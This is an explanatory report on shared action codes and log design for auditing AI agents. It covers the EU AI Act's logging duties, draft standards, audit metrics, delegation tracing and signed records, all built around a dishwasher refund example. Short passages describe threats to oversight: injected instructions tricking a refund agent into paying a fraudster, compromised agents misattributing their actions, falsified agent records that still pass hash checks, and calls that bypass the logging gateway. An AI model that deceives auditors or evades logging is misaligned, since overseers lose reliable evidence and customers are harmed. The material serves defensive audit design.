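# Standard codes for logging the consequential actions of AI systems for audit

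## Action logs, shared codes and the legal duty to keep records

An action log is a time-ordered record of what an AI system did. Firms have long kept similar records about people and machines, such as bank ledgers and ships' logbooks, because they may later need to show what happened if there is a dispute, an accident or an inspection. These records have become more important since AI systems began to issue refunds, send messages and delete files without a person approving each step. So far each organisation describes these actions in its own words. Standard action codes would replace those descriptions with one shared list, so that an outsider could read the logs of several organisations in the same way.

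An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that chooses and carries out the several steps of a task itself. The model alone only produces text or other output, so the agent acts on other systems through tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do things like look up an order, send an email or move money. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how a company's agent reads from connected systems, calls tools and modifies the company's records under delegated authority. That authority can be delegated more than once, as when an employee instructs a planning agent, which instructs an executing agent, which calls a tool that may call yet another agent.

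Each entry in an action log is called a record and describes one event. A schema is the list of fields that every record must or may have, such as the time, the agent's identity, the action and the amount. Some fields take numbers or free text. Others take only codes, such as "share" or "delete", from a fixed list that defines each one. This list is called a vocabulary. Two firms can use the same schema with different vocabularies. For example, both logs may have an "action" field, but the firms may fill it with words that nobody can match up.

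### One refund in three logs

A customer buys a dishwasher for 480 euros, and it arrives with a cracked door. She writes to the shop's AI customer-service agent. It looks up the order, checks her photograph against the returns policy, calls the payment tool and tells her the money is on its way. The 480 euros go back to her card.

Suppose the same thing happens at a department store, an electronics chain and an online marketplace, each with its own agent and its own log. The department store logs the name of the software function the agent called, such as "process_adjustment". The electronics chain logs "case resolved". The marketplace logs "payment write", meaning that the agent changed data in the payment system. All three entries are true. A consumer authority wants to know how many refunds the agents paid last March, and which firm's agent turned down the most claims.

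No one can tell from the three companies' logs how many refunds were made in March, because each log records something different. At the department store, the function that handles refunds may also handle goodwill vouchers and corrected invoices, so the count depends on what the code did in March, which may differ from what it does today. At the electronics chain, "case resolved" covers customers who received money, an apology or a refusal, and a case with two refunds appears only once. At the marketplace, "payment write" covers new charges and updated card details as well as refunds, while refusals don't appear because they write nothing to the payment system.

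The authority could look beyond the logs and ask for the department store's source code, the chain's case files and the marketplace's bank statements. That is a reasonable amount of work when one firm is under serious suspicion, but comparing a whole industry this way would require a separate investigation of each firm, with different judgement calls in each.

### Debugging logs and audit records

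The department store's function name would be a good entry in a debugging log, which programmers keep to find faults. The people who read a debugging log wrote the software or can open its code. They want function names, error messages and timings, and they lose little if they rename everything in the next release or delete the log after a week.

An audit record, by contrast, is read by someone outside the programming team, often outside the firm, who may arrive months later and may have reason to doubt the firm's own account. The draft international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. The definition covers audits by the organisation itself, by interested parties such as its customers, and by independent bodies including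 government agencies. An in-house auditor can ask a colleague what "payment write" means, but an agency examining forty firms has much more need of a term that means the same thing in all of them.

Tallam treats the audit record as evidence, not as "logging tagged for compliance", and argues that its designers should start from the needs of auditors, regulators and incident responders. Tallam links this to an old principle of computer security from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, that a system which cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Investigators could reconstruct the evidence in every trial of a prototype of the core of Tallam's design. The trials checked the design's internal claims, and Tallam leaves testing the full system against a live agent benchmark to later work.

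A firm can use one file for both purposes, and many probably do, but engineers then carry over their debugging habits. An engineer who wants to know which database the agent touched would naturally use the marketplace's label "payment write", but that label omits the one fact the consumer authority needs.

### Which actions matter, and what to ask of a code

An action is consequential if it changes something outside the AI system and matters to someone. When the shop's agent looks up the order, it changes nothing outside the system, so the lookup is not consequential. The payment is consequential, and so is the message promising the customer money. Refusing her claim is also consequential, because it closes the claim and leaves her without money the shop may owe her.

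It helps to separate an attempted action from its effect, the change it made in the world. The tool call for 480 euros is an attempt, and the money on the customer's card is the effect. The two can differ because the payment system may reject the request, hold it overnight or carry it out twice. Tallam adds that an agent can take a series of steps, each of which it has permission to take, that together do something nobody authorised. Twelve refunds to the same card might be an example. No label on a single action will solve this problem. Somebody would still have to search the logs for such a series, but shared codes would make it easier to find.

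The refund raises questions of comparability, contents, accountability and miscoding. If all three firms had used the same codes, could an auditor have compared their logs, or would differences in how the firms applied the codes have spoiled the comparison? A bare "refund" code might not give enough detail if the auditor needs to tell a partial refund from a full one, or a goodwill payment from a legal right. Would a coded log help establish whether the agent's maker, the shop, or the manager who set the agent's limits was responsible for a wrong refund? Miscoding means giving an action a code that misdescribes it, by mistake, through vagueness or on purpose. For example, a firm that logged its refusals as refunds would have a false log, even if it looked orderly.

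These questions all concern post-hoc audit, which means examining afterwards what a system did, whether it broke a rule and who was responsible. Few auditors have seriously tried a vocabulary made for AI agents, so much of the evidence comes from fields such as securities trading and medical billing, where people have coded consequential actions for years.

### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires logging for "high-risk" AI systems in the European Union, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and migration. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

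Article 12 sets a requirement on design. In the wording of the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The second paragraph, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces, ties the choice of events to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it;
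- helping the provider to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation.

Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses it. All three purposes concern how the people responsible for a single system monitor it. None involves comparing organisations, and the article does not list or name the events to be logged.

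The Act sets more detailed logging requirements for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an explanation by the German electrical engineering association, these logs must record at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. This small schema works without an action vocabulary because the system only searches for matches. It is harder to write one for a general-purpose agent with fifty tools.

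The duty to keep logs is separate from the duty to make logging possible. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their high-risk systems generate automatically, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, in both cases to the extent that they control the logs. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The condition about control matters a good deal for agents. If the electronics chain rents its agent from a software company, the software company may hold the record of the tool call, the chain may hold the case file, and only the bank may know whether the money arrived.

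Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to these logs on a reasoned request, again as far as it controls them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, also rewrote the rights of public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. These bodies can now obtain information and documentation, in accessible language and a machine-readable format, through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, which must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The electronics chain could meet the format requirement with a spreadsheet in which every row reads "case resolved".

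The same law strengthens the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Office can demand information from the operators it supervises directly and order inspections. It can impose fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily income or worldwide turnover for failure to comply. The entry "Case resolved" is not incorrect, though one could argue that it is incomplete. A regulator could judge this more easily if the log defined the term.

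These rules would not normally apply to the dishwasher case. Ordinary retail refunds are not among the uses listed in Annex III, and a customer-service agent is not a safety component of a product, so Article 12 would leave the three shops free to choose how they log. The Act's logging rules are the closest European law comes to a general duty to record what AI systems do, but they omit a large share of the consequential actions that agents now take.

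### When the duty starts to apply

The logging duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The change covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain all the duties above on recording logs, keeping them and giving them to the authorities on request. The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported.

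The legislators explained in the preamble that they acted because technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise the Act were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, stresses that the legislators chose fixed dates rather than letting the duties begin whenever the standards were ready, and advises companies not to plan on a further extension.

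According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although each country must first have set up its authority. For the next year they can enforce the Act's prohibitions and its transparency rules, including the rule that a chatbot must tell people they are dealing with an AI system, but they cannot yet enforce the record-keeping duty in Article 12.

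A high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. An auditor who compares two recruitment systems in 2028 may well find that only one of the providers has had to build logging to the standard of Article 12.

### The two logging standards

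Article 12 is short, and technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. A vocabulary in such a standard would not be compulsory, but most providers would have a strong reason to adopt it.

Two standards on logging are in preparation. The joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, is writing ISO/IEC 24970, "AI system logging". The European committees CEN and CENELEC are writing prEN 18229-1, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard; its text is public in part as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification, while the European one fits it to the Act and contains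 the annex on which the presumption of conformity rests. The European draft lists the international standard among its normative references, so some of the international standard's content will count as requirements of the European one.

Neither standard is finished. ISO/IEC 24970 went to a vote as a draft in November 2025 and had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards institute DIN, lists it as a project with a final draft for Europe. prEN 18229-1 went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, an earlier stage at which national members can still ask for substantial changes. According to the catalogue entries, prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If those dates hold, providers of Annex III systems will have the finished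 standards about six months before the duty starts.

The ISO/IEC draft of 2025 covers what should trigger a log entry, what the entry should contain, how to store it and who may see it. The triggers come from the system's own operation (errors, unusual inputs, user requests and their outcomes), automated monitoring (attacks, bias, drift in the model's behaviour) and human oversight. The draft clearly covers consequential actions, because its examples of loggable decisions include approving a transaction. A log entry "can include" an event or message code that classifies the type of event, and the draft's three examples are an error event, an inference event and a user override event.

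Codes this coarse would not distinguish a refund from a refusal, since both are actions the model inferred it should take. The code is also optional, and the draft contains no list of codes to choose from. VDE, which went through the draft clause by clause, notes that the draft does not impose a fixed schema and that the information model in its annex is a sample for providers to adapt. VDE's summary of the information to log mostly covers errors: their codes and severity, retries, fallback and recovery. The department store's agent could send 480 euros to a customer who was not entitled to the money without producing an error.

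The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to choose which events to log based on risk, and to explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. CEN's European draft takes a similar approach. It groups events by purpose (hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale, support for the deployer) and sets requirements for how a provider determines the exact events. The provider also sets a level of traceability that matches the hazards. For example, if a harm would be irreversible, the provider must retain logs until it is possible to identify and attribute the harm.

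Two definitions in the European draft are relevant to logging refunds. An "event" includes an expected change that does not occur, which gives providers a clear reason to log a refusal or an omitted payment. "Harm", however, means injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of those. A provider who chose events strictly by this definition of harm might log a refused loan but omit many ordinary payments.

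So neither draft fixes a list of action codes, and both leave the choice of events to each provider. The ISO/IEC introduction argues that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, that relevance shifts over time, and that logging costs money and can slow the system down. The same rules also have to serve a lift controller, a recruitment tool and a medical scanner. These are good arguments against a fixed list of events that everyone must record, but weaker ones against a shared list of names for the events that providers do record. Shared names would leave the selection to risk management and still let an auditor count refunds. The ISO/IEC draft already treats timestamps this way, since providers decide how precise a timestamp needs to be and the draft recommends that all of them write it in one international format, ISO 8601-1.

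European legislators have written a list of codes for AI, but the codes classify types of system rather than the actions a system takes. The list is in an annex to the Digital Omnibus, and the bodies that certify AI systems use it to state their field of competence. Systems that process text data have the code AIH 0203, and generative systems have AIH 0301. Agentic AI falls under AIH 0401, a catch-all for emerging technologies "not covered by other codes".

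A provider who follows the ISO/IEC draft will give an auditor a specification of the log's data structures, because the technical documentation must contain one. With a good specification from each firm, the auditor could write mappings, which are tables that translate one firm's codes into another's. Translating directly between every pair among thirty firms would take 435 tables, but thirty would be enough if each firm's codes were mapped to a common vocabulary, of which several drafts exist. A mapping can only translate distinctions that the original log contains. If the electronics chain logged both the refund and the refusal as "case resolved" and recorded nothing else about them, the auditor could not use a mapping to tell them apart.

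## What a log must record before an auditor can reach a verdict

An auditor can't reach a verdict from the electronics chain's log because nobody recorded whether "case resolved" meant a refund or a refusal. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out in general terms what a log needs before an audit of an AI agent can succeed. It distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed a rule and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing means examining that evidence afterwards.

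The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. To hold anyone to account for the dishwasher refund, an auditor has to establish facts about it. Because the auditor was not there, they cannot establish a fact that neither the system nor anybody else recorded. Good records are therefore necessary but not sufficient, because somebody with the power to act still has to read them.

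The claim also depends on what counts as accountability. A court can order a shop to repay a customer without knowing which part of the shop's software made the mistake, and many people would call that holding the shop accountable. The log matters more for later questions, such as whether the shop can recover the money from the agent's maker or whether a manager set the agent's limits too high.

### The five parts of a verdict

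Nian and colleagues write an audit verdict as a list of five items: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected against alteration. For the dishwasher, a full verdict might be that the agent refunded 480 euros to the customer's card; that it did so on its second attempt, after a manager approved it; that this complied with the shop's refund policy; that responsibility ran from the payment tool through the agent to the manager; and that the records are digitally signed. Each item has two metrics.

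| Part of the verdict | Does the evidence exist? | How good or how costly is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Action coverage rate: the share of policy-relevant actions that appear in the log at all | Record fidelity: the average share of the fields needed to reconstruct an action that the log preserves |
| Context | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that an auditor can identify from the log | Gap burden: the total length of the phases missing from the log, in time or in steps |
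| Compliance | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of policies that the log settles one way or the other | Audit detection latency: the time from a violation to the moment when the log makes it possible to determine it |
| Responsibility | Attribution completeness: the share of actions with a full chain, from the component that acted back to whoever gave the authority | Attribution chain depth: the average number of links that an auditor can recover |
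| Integrity | Integrity strength: one of four levels, from none to signed | Verification cost: the time and computing needed to check the whole log |

A log can have a high coverage rate and low fidelity, or the reverse. Suppose an agent pays 100 refunds and the log has an entry for each, but every entry holds only one of the five fields needed to reconstruct a refund. The coverage rate is 1 and the fidelity is 0.2. If the log instead had complete entries for 20 refunds and none for the rest, the coverage rate would be 0.2 and the fidelity 1, because fidelity is an average over logged actions only. Similarly, phase coverage can be 0.9 whether a missing phase had one step or a thousand.

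Nian and colleagues call a run of an agent auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on seven of the ten metrics. They leave out detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, which describe how slow or laborious an audit will be. They acknowledge that they give no guidance on where to set the thresholds.

A more serious difficulty is that an auditor often cannot calculate these metrics. The coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that were recorded, but an auditor cannot tell from the log alone how many took place. The paper describes a similar problem with phases. If a log contains no approval step, nobody may have approved the refund, or the system may have failed to record the approval. So the metrics work best in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows what happened, or in a deployment that has an independent record to compare with the log.

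In the formal model behind the metrics, each step of a run has a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. The context includes things like approvals and the chain of callers. An action code records only the type, so even with a perfect vocabulary of codes, the log schema would have to provide for the other four.

### The 200-euro rule

Suppose the department store adopts the rule "refunds above 200 euros need prior human approval". Nian and colleagues call this a structural policy, one that a machine can check from recorded fields. Checking a log against the rule gives one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable.

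A rule is undecidable if it requires a field that is missing from every record that could bear on it. The proof takes a few lines. To decide the rule, the auditor needs every field it requires. The amount may be in one record and the approval in another, so the auditor may pool the fields from all the relevant records. But pooling cannot supply a field that none of them contains, so the auditor cannot decide the rule.

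Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, and it nearly follows from the word "requires". It matters in practice because it means that logging more events does not make up for a missing field. If refund records omit the amount, an auditor cannot decide whether the 200-euro rule was followed, whether there is one record or a million. An engineer who drops a field from the schema can make a whole class of rules impossible to check.

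A sequel, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026), contains a more precise test. If the firm could have either kept the rule or broken it and left exactly the same records, an auditor who reads only those records has to give the same answer in both cases. Either "complied" or "violated" would be wrong in one of them, so the only sound answer is "undecidable".

This test works on individual refunds. Take four that the store's agent paid on the same day:

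- Refund A was for 150 euros, without approval.
- Refund B was for 480 euros. A manager approved it at 10:02 and the agent paid it at 10:05.
- Refund C was for 480 euros. The agent paid it at 10:05 and a manager approved it at 10:40.
- Refund D was for 480 euros, and nobody ever approved it.

| Refund | Full log | Without amounts | Without approvals | Without the order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
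| A | complies | undecidable | complies | complies |
| B | complies | complies | undecidable | undecidable |
| C | violates | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| D | violates | undecidable | undecidable | violates |

If the log leaves out amounts, the auditor can clear only refund B, which had prior approval and so complies whatever its size. Refunds A and D look identical. If the log leaves out approvals, the auditor can clear only refund A, which was too small to need one. If the store logs dates but not times, the auditor can't tell the order of events on the same day. Refunds B and C then look the same, because each is a payment of 480 euros with an approval on the same day.

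The proposition is too coarse for this last case because it uses one list of required fields for the whole rule. It would make the rule undecidable once the order is gone, although refund D is enough to show that the store broke it. Zhao and colleagues prove that one authenticated exception contradicts a claim that every action complied, provided that the log of approvals is complete for the period. If approvals are missing from the log, refund D might have been approved. Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, because the auditor needs to show that the records include every relevant refund and that each one complied.

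Zhao and colleagues also argue that an approval record must include the details of the action that the person approved. If a manager approved a refund of 250 euros and the agent paid 480, a field containing only "approved: yes" would hide the difference. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The firm's policy required a permission from a separate authorisation server. The agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed one email, but the server's complete log held no permission for it, so the email broke the policy. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour had been lost in a storage migration. They judge that case "undecidable", because a permission might have existed. Neither a chat confirmation nor a server permission would show whether the person understood what they were approving.

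An auditor also needs the action code to apply the 200-euro rule. If a log records every amount, approval and time but labels each entry "payment write", as the marketplace's does, the auditor cannot tell a refund of 480 euros from a charge of 480 euros. A shared "refund" code would solve only that problem, and the store would still need to record the amount, the approval and the order. Some rules require judgment whatever fields the schema contains. To check "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", somebody has to read the message and decide whether it contains such information.

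### Whose authority the agent was using

An auditor who finds that a refund broke the rule will next ask under whose authority the agent paid it. A person or service may give an agent a lasting authorisation, called a delegation, that covers many actions in several systems. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026), who work at Cisco's log-analysis company Splunk, prove that ordinary logs are not, in general, enough to determine which actions belonged to which delegation.

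Their example is an agent working under two delegations at once. Its log contains six events, each with a trace label, which engineers use to link steps that caused one another:

1. The agent reads a file in Drive (trace A).
2. It reads a channel in Slack, a messaging service (trace B).
3. It reads another file in Drive (trace A).
4. It reads a page in Confluence, a company wiki (trace B).
5. It posts a message in Slack (trace B).
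6. It writes a file in Drive (trace A).

One possible assignment follows the traces, with events 1, 3 and 6 in the first delegation and events 2, 4 and 5 in the second. Mishra and Sharad's alternative puts all the Drive events in the first delegation, but these are also events 1, 3 and 6, so the two assignments are the same. Putting all the work on documents (events 1, 3, 4 and 6) in the first delegation and the two Slack events in the second fixes the example. Event 4 then moves from the second delegation to the first, but the log is identical because it has no field for the delegation.

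The difference could matter a good deal if the wiki page was confidential, because an investigator would want to know whether its contents ended up in the Slack message. The assignment by traces puts reading the page and posting in Slack under the same delegation. In the repaired alternative, the person who authorised the Slack post never authorised the agent to read the page.

The general proof is sound and works in the same way. If a log has at least two events and no information about delegations, the events can be divided between two delegations in different ways without changing the log, so nobody can work out the true division from it. Six events can be divided in 62 ways if each delegation covers at least one event. As with the missing field, the conclusion is close to the assumption. The proof rules out certainty, but an investigator might still guess well from times, user names and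 tools.

Engineers often attach a session or task number to each event. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why this does not solve the problem. Sub-agents may run in their own sessions, which splits one delegation across several numbers. Retrying a failed step can also open another session. Finally, a plain number cannot show that one delegation came from another. Suppose a manager authorises a planning agent to clear a backlog of returns, and the planning agent passes the damaged goods to a refund agent. The 480-euro refund is logged under the refund agent's session number, which does not link it to the manager.

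Mishra and Sharad propose that each event carry a delegation identifier, and that a delegation created under another one also record its parent. An auditor can then trace the refund back to the manager, or find everything that any agent did under the manager's authority. A gateway, which is software between the agents and their tools, supplies the identifiers and ties each one to an authenticated person or service. If agents could write their own identifiers, a compromised agent could attribute its actions to somebody else's delegation. The gateway also marks any action without a delegation as unbound, and translates each tool's operations into a short list of shared verbs such as "read" and "share".

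This gives the auditor a chain of authority but no evidence of intent. If hidden instructions in a document trick the refund agent into paying a fraudster, the payment still appears under the manager's delegation.

### How well guesswork does in a simulation

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and three to seven tools. Each delegation produced 20 to 500 events, 10 to 40 per cent of users had overlapping delegations, and 60 to 80 per cent of events carried a trace label. They ran each of three workflows 3,000 times. In the first, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and writes a summary. In the second, agents start other agents. In the third, an agent works by trial and error, with many retries.

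The authors then tried to reconstruct the delegations without identifiers, using three baseline methods:

- Trace grouping puts events with the same trace label together. If there is no label, it falls back on the session or task number, or leaves the event on its own.
- Time-window grouping puts together events that happened within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, whichever worked best for the workflow.
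- Combined grouping uses traces, sessions, time, user, agent and tool together, roughly as security analysts do now.

They counted how many different groupings fitted the same log, where 1 is ideal. They also measured recall, the share of a delegation's true events that the method found. These are the medians, with the number of groupings first and recall second:

| Workflow | Trace grouping | Time-window grouping | Combined grouping |
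|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reading | 1; 0.06 | 169; 1 | 1,543; 1 |
| Agents starting agents | 1; 1 | 10,856; 1 | 107,718; 1 |
| Trial and error | 1; 0.04 | 130; 1 | 1,107; 1 |

Trace grouping gave a single answer, but in two of the workflows it found only about one in twenty of a typical delegation's events. The other methods found all the events of a typical delegation but left the investigator with at least a hundred possible groupings. Time-window grouping was also less reliable at the lower end, where its fifth-percentile recall was 0.79 for parallel reading and 0.68 for trial and error. (In their discussion, Mishra and Sharad attribute the 10,856 to trace grouping and the 0.79 to combined grouping, which contradicts their own results table.)

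High recall alone does not show that events were grouped correctly, because a method that put every event into one group would score 1, and the study did not measure how many events were wrongly included. The workflow with sub-agents was also too easy a test. In the parallel and trial-and-error workflows, a typical delegation broke into 35 and 55 disconnected pieces respectively, but with sub-agents every delegation formed one connected trace. The study describes this as a coincidence of the set-up. As a result, the simulation did not test sub-agents whose traces break apart, where parent identifiers should help most.

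The proposed model scored perfectly on the events it covered, with one grouping and a recall of 1. The design guarantees this result, as the paper says, because the gateway that writes the delegation identifiers also supplies the correct answers. The model misses actions that bypass the gateway, such as an agent's direct call to a payment service. At best, an investigator might notice that a tool on the firm's list had produced no events.

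In a small trial with real tool calls, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each event, and the gateway's delay was below 0.3 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. The simulation is weak evidence of how often real investigators would make mistakes, but recording the delegation when the agent acts appears to add little overhead compared with the work of inferring it afterwards.

### The evidence in "Auditable Agents"

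Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results, all from their own tools. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner that produced the first set. The scanner searches an agent's code and configuration for security flaws such as exposed passwords, excessive permissions and tools that run whatever the model sends them. In six well-known open-source agent projects, it reported 617 findings and rated 44 per cent of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

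The paper argues that a system with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure the projects' logs, so it does not show how many could support an audit.

It is also unclear how many of the 617 findings are real flaws. On a test set with 42 known vulnerabilities, the scanner found 40 and raised six false alarms. But when Nian and colleagues ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 findings as probable false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which describes another auditing tool, notes that reading code cannot show whether anyone could trigger a flaw in a running agent. It also reports that Agent Audit found no validated vulnerabilities in the agent-building platform Langflow.

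The second result is how long it takes to check a tool call before it runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a firewall that checks each call and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th percentile was 23.1 milliseconds. Language models commonly take between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the added delay.

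This is good evidence that a firm can check and record calls as they happen. The 8.3 milliseconds cover extracting the call's contents, a network round trip, classification and the policy check. Yuan and colleagues do not list signing the record among these steps, so producing a signed log may take somewhat longer. The firewall cannot detect calls that bypass it, and its record of which component made a call is more reliable than its record of the chain of authority behind the call.

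The third set of results concerns what an auditor can recover once the logs are gone. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each agent biases its choice of words very slightly according to a secret key. An auditor who holds the keys can then work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the right agent. In a harder test on transcripts without agent names, it identified the right agent in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, against at most 4.2 per cent for other methods.

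That helps somewhat when several agents have written a disputed report. But the agents have to embed the signal beforehand, and it identifies who wrote a text, not who took an action, so it could not show that anyone paid a refund. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited a deployed system, from its records to a verdict with all five parts.

### Signed records and false codes

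The last part of the verdict is integrity, which Nian and colleagues grade in four levels:

- At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- At level 1 the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects their contents.
- At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change, so altering one entry breaks the chain that follows.
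- At level 3, entries or batches also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the firm's own system.

A firm that signs an old log today protects it only against later changes, and somebody may already have altered it. Zhao and colleagues add that a firm in control of the whole log could rewrite the chain and sign it again without detection, unless an outside party holds an earlier checkpoint to compare it with.

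All four levels concern what happens to an entry after the software has written it. Suppose the electronics chain's agent refuses a claim, but its software logs the code "refund" and then adds the hash and the signature. Every later check succeeds because nobody has altered the record, even though it was false from the start.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can verify even when the software that runs an agent falsifies the agent's record. They modified the coding agent aider to omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and to invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified on all 28 records. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

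Records can be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, rejects certain replies from the model, such as those with several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps in 19 of the 28 unmodified runs in one set.

Careful reading does not reliably catch altered records either. In one test, a single detail was changed in each of 115 records, and AI models and people were asked to spot the altered copies. The best model caught 49 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the unaltered originals. The human annotators, voting in groups of three, caught 37 per cent of the altered copies.

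A second record, kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. In it, Dai and colleagues logged everything that passed between the agent and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. Comparing this record with the agent's own exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The researchers had set their rules before the runs, which makes the result fairly convincing, although it covers only coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes.

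For a refund, the bank's records could serve as the second record. They would expose the electronics chain's false entry, because no money reached the customer. But if the shop had paid 480 euros as a goodwill gesture and logged it as a refund owed by law, the bank's records would not reveal the false code, because the payment would look the same either way. The auditor would need the case file and a definition of "refund" precise enough to decide whether the payment counted as a refund.

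## What the action codes themselves have to express

Suppose the three shops agree to attach the code "refund" to every log entry about a refund. The code could still mean that the agent requested a 480-euro refund, that the money reached the customer's card, or that the payment system reported success. Usually all three are true, but when they are not, an auditor has to know which one the code stands for.

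### Attempts, effects and observations

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes what an agent did as an "effect history", which contains attempts, their effects and observations. An observation is the information that the system running the agent has about the outcome of an attempt (confirmed, failed or unknown). One operation, such as paying a particular invoice, may take several attempts.

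An effect either happened or did not, so "unknown" describes only the system's knowledge. An agent may have to act before the system learns more.

### An invoice paid twice

In one of their examples, an agent pays an invoice. Suppose the invoice is for 1,200 euros and the agent sends two payments, but an acknowledgement arrives only for the second.

| Step | In the world | What the system knows |
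|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent asks the payment tool to pay | The request is on its way | It sent a request |
| 2. The payment goes through | The supplier has 1,200 euros | Nothing new |
| 3. No acknowledgement arrives | The supplier has 1,200 euros | First outcome unknown |
| 4. The agent tries again | A second request is on its way | It sent a second request |
| 5. The second payment goes through | The supplier has 2,400 euros | Second payment confirmed, first still unknown |

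If the log allows only "success" and "failure", an engineer has to choose one of them for the first attempt, whose acknowledgement was lost. If it is logged as "failure", an auditor would conclude that only 1,200 euros had left the account, although both payments went through. Logging it as "success" gives the right total here. But if the network had lost the request instead of the acknowledgement, the system would also have received no reply and logged "success", and the log would show two payments where there was one. With "unknown" as a third value, the auditor would at least know to ask the bank about the first payment.

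Many logs would record "timeout" here, which is true but means only that the agent stopped waiting. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) lists five possible outcomes for a request: the service never carries it out, carries it out, carries it out late, carries out part of it, or carries it out twice. A timeout on a single payment fits the first three, and a timeout on a batch of payments can also mean that only some were made. Even "success" doesn't show that the service carried out the request only once, because the network may deliver one request twice and return a single acknowledgement.

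The agent could check the account before trying again, but a reply of "not found" is ambiguous. The payment may have failed for good, still be in progress, or have gone through without yet appearing in the list the agent reads (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*).

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. If an agent always gets an invoice paid within ten minutes, even when the network loses its first request, it must send a second request within that time. If the first request instead takes an hour, the agent sees exactly what it would see during those ten minutes if the request were lost, so it sends the second request and the supplier is paid twice. The agent could avoid this by waiting if it knew the longest time a request can take, but few services publish such a limit.

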